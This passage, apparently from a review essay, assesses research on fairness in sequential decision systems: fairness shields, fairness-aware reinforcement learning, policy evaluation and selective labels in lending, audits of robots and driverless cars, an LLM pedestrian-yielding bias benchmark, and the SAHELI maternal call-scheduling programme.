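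Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett cite this work in their background section as one of the few attempts to define fairness for MDPs. Their remark in section 6.3 would be easier to defend if they wrote that planners often lack the information about groups that fairness constraints need.

### Overriding decisions at run time

A developer may have to correct a system without being able to inspect its model. One way to do this is with a fairness shield, a separate program that monitors the system's decisions and changes some of them. In *Fairness Shields*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) designed shields for classifiers that accept or reject people one at a time. The shield receives each person's group, the recommended decision and the cost of changing it. It also counts how many people from each group have appeared and how many it has accepted. It uses these counts to calculate the lowest-cost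 way to meet the fairness limit by a set deadline, such as the hundredth applicant.

The shield is in effect a small planner with memory. A shield that monitored the plant's coin tosses could let chance decide until C had lost power at five peaks out of ten, and then send the remaining outages to B.

Cano and colleagues tested shields on standard datasets about income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending. Without a shield, the classifiers broke the parity limit by the deadline in 44% of cases and the equal-opportunity limit in 65%. Shielded classifiers never broke either limit. At a limit of 0.1, enforcing parity lowered accuracy by less than 9 percentage points on average in every test. Enforcing equal opportunity lowered it by more than 50 points on German credit data, which would make the classifier close to useless. The shield needs the protected attribute, and its calculations assume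 that decisions don't change who applies next. Cano and colleagues say their algorithm could be adapted for cases where decisions do change this, but they left that for future work.

These shields do nothing until a limit is close and then take over completely. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, replaced the sudden override with a random one that becomes more likely as the record becomes more unfair. Suppose two companies have paid equally for advertising but the system shows company A's advert 65% of the time. To bring the long-run share to 50%, the shield has to replace about 23% of A's adverts, or 15% of all decisions. Its target must be below 50%, because its chance of intervening falls to zero at the target, and a target of 50% would leave the share somewhere above that.

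The new shields keep the share within a tolerated range with high probability in the short term and bring it to the target in the long term. Their guarantees are weaker if the system's own tendencies keep changing. A strong enough shield can then hold the long-run share within a range, but no shield can guarantee an exact target while leaving the system any real influence over decisions. Feedback from decisions to people is one reason those tendencies might change, so shields are least reliable in the settings that most call for sequential models.

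### Policies learned from experience

Observation 4.1 contrasts predictive systems, which use learned functions, with sequential systems, which use planners. This was a simplification even in 2023, since the paper allows for reinforcement learning. Later work has weakened the contrast further.

Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, trained systems to hire job applicants and to detect credit card fraud. They extended the MDP to identify individuals and groups, and kept a record of past decisions to calculate fairness. Each fairness measure is zero when treatment is equal and negative otherwise, so it can serve as an extra reward. Unlike the penalty on cutting off C, these rewards stay separate from the task reward. The method produces policies that balance fairness and performance differently, and the people responsible choose among them.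 The researchers found fairer policies with only a minor loss of performance. In these simulations too, group and individual fairness did not always coincide.

Others have used fairness as a constraint on learning, which is further evidence against the remark in 6.3. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) requires group fairness at every step. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each group its own policy and transition function, and limits the difference between the groups' total rewards on every task. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) handles many overlapping groups by crediting the reward in each state to every group that the state's features match.

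Even the claim that developers can't usefully augment data has exceptions. Alamdari and colleagues built FairQCM, a learning algorithm that generates extra training examples by working out what would have happened under different circumstances. At the plant, it could reuse the record of one peak as if B had been the last to lose power instead of C. FairQCM learned fair policies from less experience than methods without this step.

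Learning hasn't removed the developer's hypothesis about the world, though. Cimpean and colleagues trained their systems in simulators based on real data, and somebody had to decide how those simulators would respond to each action. Some of the missing information is hard to obtain outside a simulator. An employer can see how well the people it hired perform, but not how the people it rejected would have done. Observation 4.2 therefore still applies to much of this work, even where 4.1 no longer does. Learning can also make a policy harder to check. A developer can list the hand-built plant's action in each of its 3,000 states, but no one can read such a list for a policy that covers billions.

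## Testing and auditing a policy before and after deployment

Suppose the power plant's developer now has a policy that meets a fairness limit in the model. Observation 5.3 of *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* lists ways to test such a policy without running it on a real grid, and observation 5.2 adds a test of how the whole system performs its task. An evaluator would probably start with the test that takes the fewest resources.

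### Checks on the policy

The test that takes the least effort is to look at which action the policy prescribes in a few chosen states, especially those where rewards conflict. At a peak with a 20 kW shortfall, the original policy cuts off C, which leaves the least power unserved, so the action looks right. The evaluator would miss that C loses power at every peak. This test also cannot reveal anything that the state leaves out.

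A more methodical check is to calculate the chance of reaching a bad state. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett give the example of a neighbourhood losing power at some point in the next year. If the risk on each day is p and the days are independent, that chance is

1 − (1 − p)³⁶⁵

A daily outage risk of 0.2% gives about a 52% chance of at least one outage in a year, and a daily risk of 0.4% gives about 77%. A modelling error of 0.2 percentage points would be hard to detect in a month of records, yet it changes the annual figure by 25 points. These figures also assume that outages on different days are independent. If the same number of outage days always came in three-day spells, a daily risk of 0.2% would give only about a 22% chance of an outage in a year.

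This measure can also hide unfairness. Suppose the daily risk of an outage is 0.2% in A and 0.4% in C. Over five years, the chance of at least one outage is 97.4% in A and 99.9% in C. These figures are almost equal, although C can expect twice as many outages. An evaluator who wants to compare neighbourhoods should count outages instead. Someone also has to list the bad states in advance, and "C has lost power at every peak this year" can be a state only if the model keeps a record of past outages.

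Simulating many runs shows how much results vary around the average, such as how often a coin toss between B and C favours one of them. However, the simulation normally uses the planner's own transition probabilities. If the daily risk is 0.2% in the model but 0.4% in reality, a million simulated years will give a precise but wrong answer of 52%.

The evaluator can deal with some of these errors by varying the transition function. The model assumes that a high price lowers demand by 7 kW per neighbourhood. If the actual reduction is less than about 6.7 kW, demand stays above capacity and the plant cuts off C. Evaluators typically compare such "possible worlds" by total reward, which would show a loss but not that C bears all of it. Developers can also use a robust MDP to plan for a range of transition functions from the start, but neither approach covers possibilities that nobody thought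 of.

Developers compare policies from different models by measuring the task directly, for example by counting the boxes a robot loads into a truck. For the plant, they could measure the energy delivered. Comparing the policies' values doesn't work, because doubling every reward doubles the value without changing what the system does. Direct measurement is often the most expensive test, since it requires a complete working system, and the total energy delivered still doesn't show who went without power.

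### Why full evaluation needs deployment

According to observation 5.1, developers must deploy a sequential system to evaluate it fully. Mistakes in the model are nearly impossible to find until the system acts and the world responds, which makes evaluation slow, expensive and often unsafe. By contrast, researchers can measure the fairness of a predictive system with only the model, some data and a computer.

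That contrast holds for error rates but not for long-term effects. Records of past loans do not show what people's credit scores would have been under another lending rule, so Liu and colleagues had to assume how loans change scores. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett concede that some harms of predictive systems also appear only in deployment, and the difference seems to be one of degree.

Evaluators can also learn something about a new policy from records made under an old one, a technique called off-policy evaluation. In *Decisions and Deployment*, Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) describe using it to train a system that schedules calls to mothers in India. Off-policy evaluation requires records of earlier decisions, which contain little information about actions the old policy never took. Observation 5.1 is therefore most convincing for a system that is the first of its kind.

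A one-year trial could also easily fail to reveal the modelling error, because a neighbourhood with a 0.4% daily risk of an outage has a 23% chance of having none in the first year.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett argue that a deployed sequential system has an advantage because it can observe its reward after each action, whereas a predictive system generally gets no feedback on whether its predictions were right. Lending doesn't fit this contrast well. With either kind of system, a bank learns whether the borrowers it accepted repay, but never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

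Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, call this feedback uncertainty, one of six kinds in their classification. The others concern which inequalities to correct, how well the data represent the population, how well the variables measure what matters, whether the model is right, and how reliable each prediction is. Lenders tend to have less data on groups they have long excluded, which makes predictions about those groups less certain, so a cautious lender may keep refusing them.

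To study this, Lee and colleagues simulated 20,000 loan applicants, which let them know whether each refused applicant would have repaid. They added different kinds of bias to the data and compared five lenders, each of which updated a simple statistical model every quarter:

- one relied on its predictions alone;
- one also lent to some uncertain applicants at random;
- one favoured uncertain applicants with a higher predicted chance of repayment;
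- one chose among applicants whose margin of error crossed the approval threshold;
- one included the estimated results of refused loans in the score it tried to maximise.

In the main text, they report that the last of these lenders reduced the gaps between groups with little or no loss of profit when the repayment data were biased. In their appendix, however, that lender was consistently the least profitable, and it had the worst gaps when a biased substitute replaced the applicants' true income. The lender that favoured likely repayers made the most profit in nearly every condition, and none of the five was the fairest in all of them.

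The paper's printed formula for training the last lender also has a problem. It credits the lender with the expected profit on a loan even when the lender refuses it. If the predictions are accurate, lending and refusing then score the same on average, so the formula gives no reason to choose one over the other. An earlier formula in the paper sensibly rewards the lender for refusing people who would default. The later one may be a misprint, but anyone relying on this lender's results should check the code.

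Lending to applicants whose repayment is uncertain produces information, but it also treats similar people differently by chance. Lee and colleagues warn that this may violate individual fairness and, in some places, anti-discrimination law.

An evaluator who skips such experiments and checks only accepted applicants can be badly misled. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, proved that a fairness gap of zero among accepted people does not guarantee a gap of zero overall. The check is useless for equality of opportunity, which here compares acceptance rates among people who would repay. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups would repay, and the lender accepts 90 from one group and 30 from the other. The lender observes repayment only among people it accepted, so the acceptance rate among observed repayers is 100% in both groups.

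The lender can fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but these bring their own error. When comparing the share of each group that would repay,

observed gap = true gap + r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀

where r is the share of a group that the lender rejects and ε is the average amount by which it overestimates repayment among those people. Suppose it rejects 20% of group 1 and 60% of group 0, and overestimates repayment by 10 percentage points in both. The error is 0.02 − 0.06, or −0.04. If group 1's true repayment rate is 4 points higher, the gap disappears from the lender's figures, even though its predictions are equally wrong about both groups.

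Valdrighi and colleagues designed a learning algorithm that keeps accepting some of the people it might otherwise reject, so that it has some evidence for its predictions about them. They tested it in simulations that start from real data but use invented rules for how people change. In lending, fairness methods based only on accepted applicants left average gaps of 0.30 to 0.41, while the new algorithm left 0.03. However, each lender started with 1,000 units, and the new algorithm averaged 1,246, compared with 1,625 for a lender that sought only reward, so its gain was about 60% smaller. In a simulation of school admissions, the new algorithm still left a gap of 0.12, and a method with access to the true outcomes did no better.

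### Obstacles to outside audits

An outside auditor has less information than the developer. Observation 4.4 is that developers choose state factors largely by instinct and seldom publish their reasons. An auditor who notices that the plant's state has no factor for medical equipment can't tell whether the developer ever considered including one.

The auditor also needs the machine, the policy, and the software that turns sensor readings into states and actions into movements (observation 5.5). For a self-driving car, that means the car and all of its software. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett add that the public and regulators may not know where sequential systems are in use, because they are often parts of larger systems.

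Tools for explaining policies could help, but they lag behind tools for explaining predictions (observation 6.6). For example, researchers have worked on telling a refused borrower what to change to get a loan, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for C's residents, who can do little about their neighbourhood being the smallest. Researchers have also studied systems that keep a human involved, but outside military work they have rarely treated this as an ethical problem.

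These obstacles are real, but the statement in observation 3.3 that research on fairness audits of sequential systems is "absent from the literature" is too strong. Civic and Responsible AI's publication list *Robots, safety, and bias* includes a 2020 study by Brandão and others that applied definitions of fairness to a rescue robot's routes and simulated its deployment. In 2021, Brandão found in simulations that standard methods for sending robots across an area favour some social groups when groups live in separate places. In 2023, Zhou and Brandão audited delivery drones using real population data and found noise hotspots extending far beyond the warehouses. Simulated audits like these don't require a company's machine, but they test the researchers' version of the system, so they can't show what a deployed one has done.

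### Who is harmed by systems in use

Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett knew of no rigorous empirical research on the harms of deployed sequential systems, even on the basic question "Who is harmed?" (observation 5.4). There is now good evidence about the total harm from driverless cars. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reported in September 2026 that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) reports that the analysis covers 271 million miles and that the difference was larger for pedestrians and cyclists.

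Waymo produced that analysis itself, but an independent one had a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, or 68% fewer for Waymo, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026) notes in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers, which complicates the comparison. The average may also hide local differences, as Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception.

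These real-world outcomes partly answer the question because they separate pedestrians and cyclists from other road users. But the totals can't show whether every social group benefits. Suppose one group would have accounted for a tenth of the injury crashes and became no safer. If injury crashes among everyone else fell by 91%, the total would still fall by 82%.

Evidence about social groups comes from a benchmark instead. Some researchers want to use general-purpose language models to make driving decisions. In American studies, human drivers yielded less often to Black pedestrians, who waited 32% longer as a result, and the models might have learned a similar bias. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this. The researchers had an AI model describe photographs of real street scenes in which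 a pedestrian was about to cross, checked the descriptions by hand and kept 3,157. They added details about the pedestrian, changed nothing else, and asked four models whether to stop.

The model Qwen-3 stopped in 92% of scenes that didn't mention gender, 61% of scenes with a female pedestrian and 10% of scenes with a paralysed pedestrian. Llama-3.1 stopped for at least 99.6% of pedestrians in every disability category except "paralysed", where it stopped for 95%. GPT-4o almost always stopped, and most of the differences between groups of pedestrians were not statistically significant.

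Yoldas and colleagues also tested models on photographs, using each model's own labels for the pedestrian's characteristics. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of people it labeled as having fair white skin and for none it labeled as having dark skin. SPHINX stopped more often for people it labeled Black than for those it labeled white. The photograph results are weaker evidence because the scenes differed in other ways. Stopping rates were typically only 1% to 30%, even in scenes where the model had already determined that the car needed to stop, so these models were unfit for driving.

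The benchmark tests single answers from mostly small models, not a car's behaviour over a journey, and none of its results are about Waymo. But it shows that auditors can examine one component without having the whole car, which weakens observation 5.5 for systems built on publicly available models. It also revealed a new obstacle, which is that GPT-4o would not guess the characteristics of people in photographs. This safeguard against misuse made the audit impossible for that model.

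A healthcare program is a better test of observation 5.4. The Indian charity ARMMAN sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers, many of whom gradually stop listening. Health workers can phone only some of them each week. Since April 2022, a system called SAHELI has chosen whom to call, and Verma and colleagues report that it has benefited more than 350,000 mothers. SAHELI models each mother as an MDP with two states, listening and not listening. It calculates how large a bonus for not calling her would make not calling as good as calling, and health workers phone the mothers with the largest bonuses.

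ARMMAN and its research partners tested this approach in randomised trials, the first before Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett posted their paper. Among 23,003 mothers over seven weeks, the loss of listeners was 32% smaller with the system's calls than with no calls. Calling mothers in rotation reduced the loss by only 5%, which could easily have been chance. In a later study, interviewers asked mothers about their health after giving birth. The average score for still taking calcium pills was 0.31 among mothers the system had selected and called, and 0.24 among similar mothers who received no call. For iron pills, the scores were 0.28 and 0.23. Verma and colleagues call both improvements significant, but the iron result has a p-value of 0.098, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also asked about other health topics but highlight only three questions, so some of the improvement may be luck.

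This is rigorous evidence from a deployed sequential system, but it covers only average benefits. SAHELI may keep passing over mothers whose behaviour a call is unlikely to change, whereas rotation gives everyone a turn. Verma and colleagues do not report results by income, education or language, although ARMMAN records all three. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) reports that ARMMAN's staff examined the mothers selected in a simulation and found no specific bias, which is reassuring but falls well short of an independent audit.

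Two studies give reasons for closer checks. *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling* (2026) simulated a different problem and found that the same kind of ranking gave less service to a group whose jobs were longer and more urgent, though the gap shrank as capacity grew. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024) used data on 2,127 mothers in Mumbai to explore what would happen if the reward favoured those at higher medical risk. Calls shifted to them from some other mothers, who then listened less, so whom the system helps depends on the choice of reward.

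*Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program* (2024) proposes an algorithm for scheduling calls in Kilkari, a larger Indian programme of health calls. Citing earlier studies, it suggests that better scheduling could reduce inequality. But the researchers had no demographic data on the women who receive the calls, so they could not make even a basic comparison between social groups.
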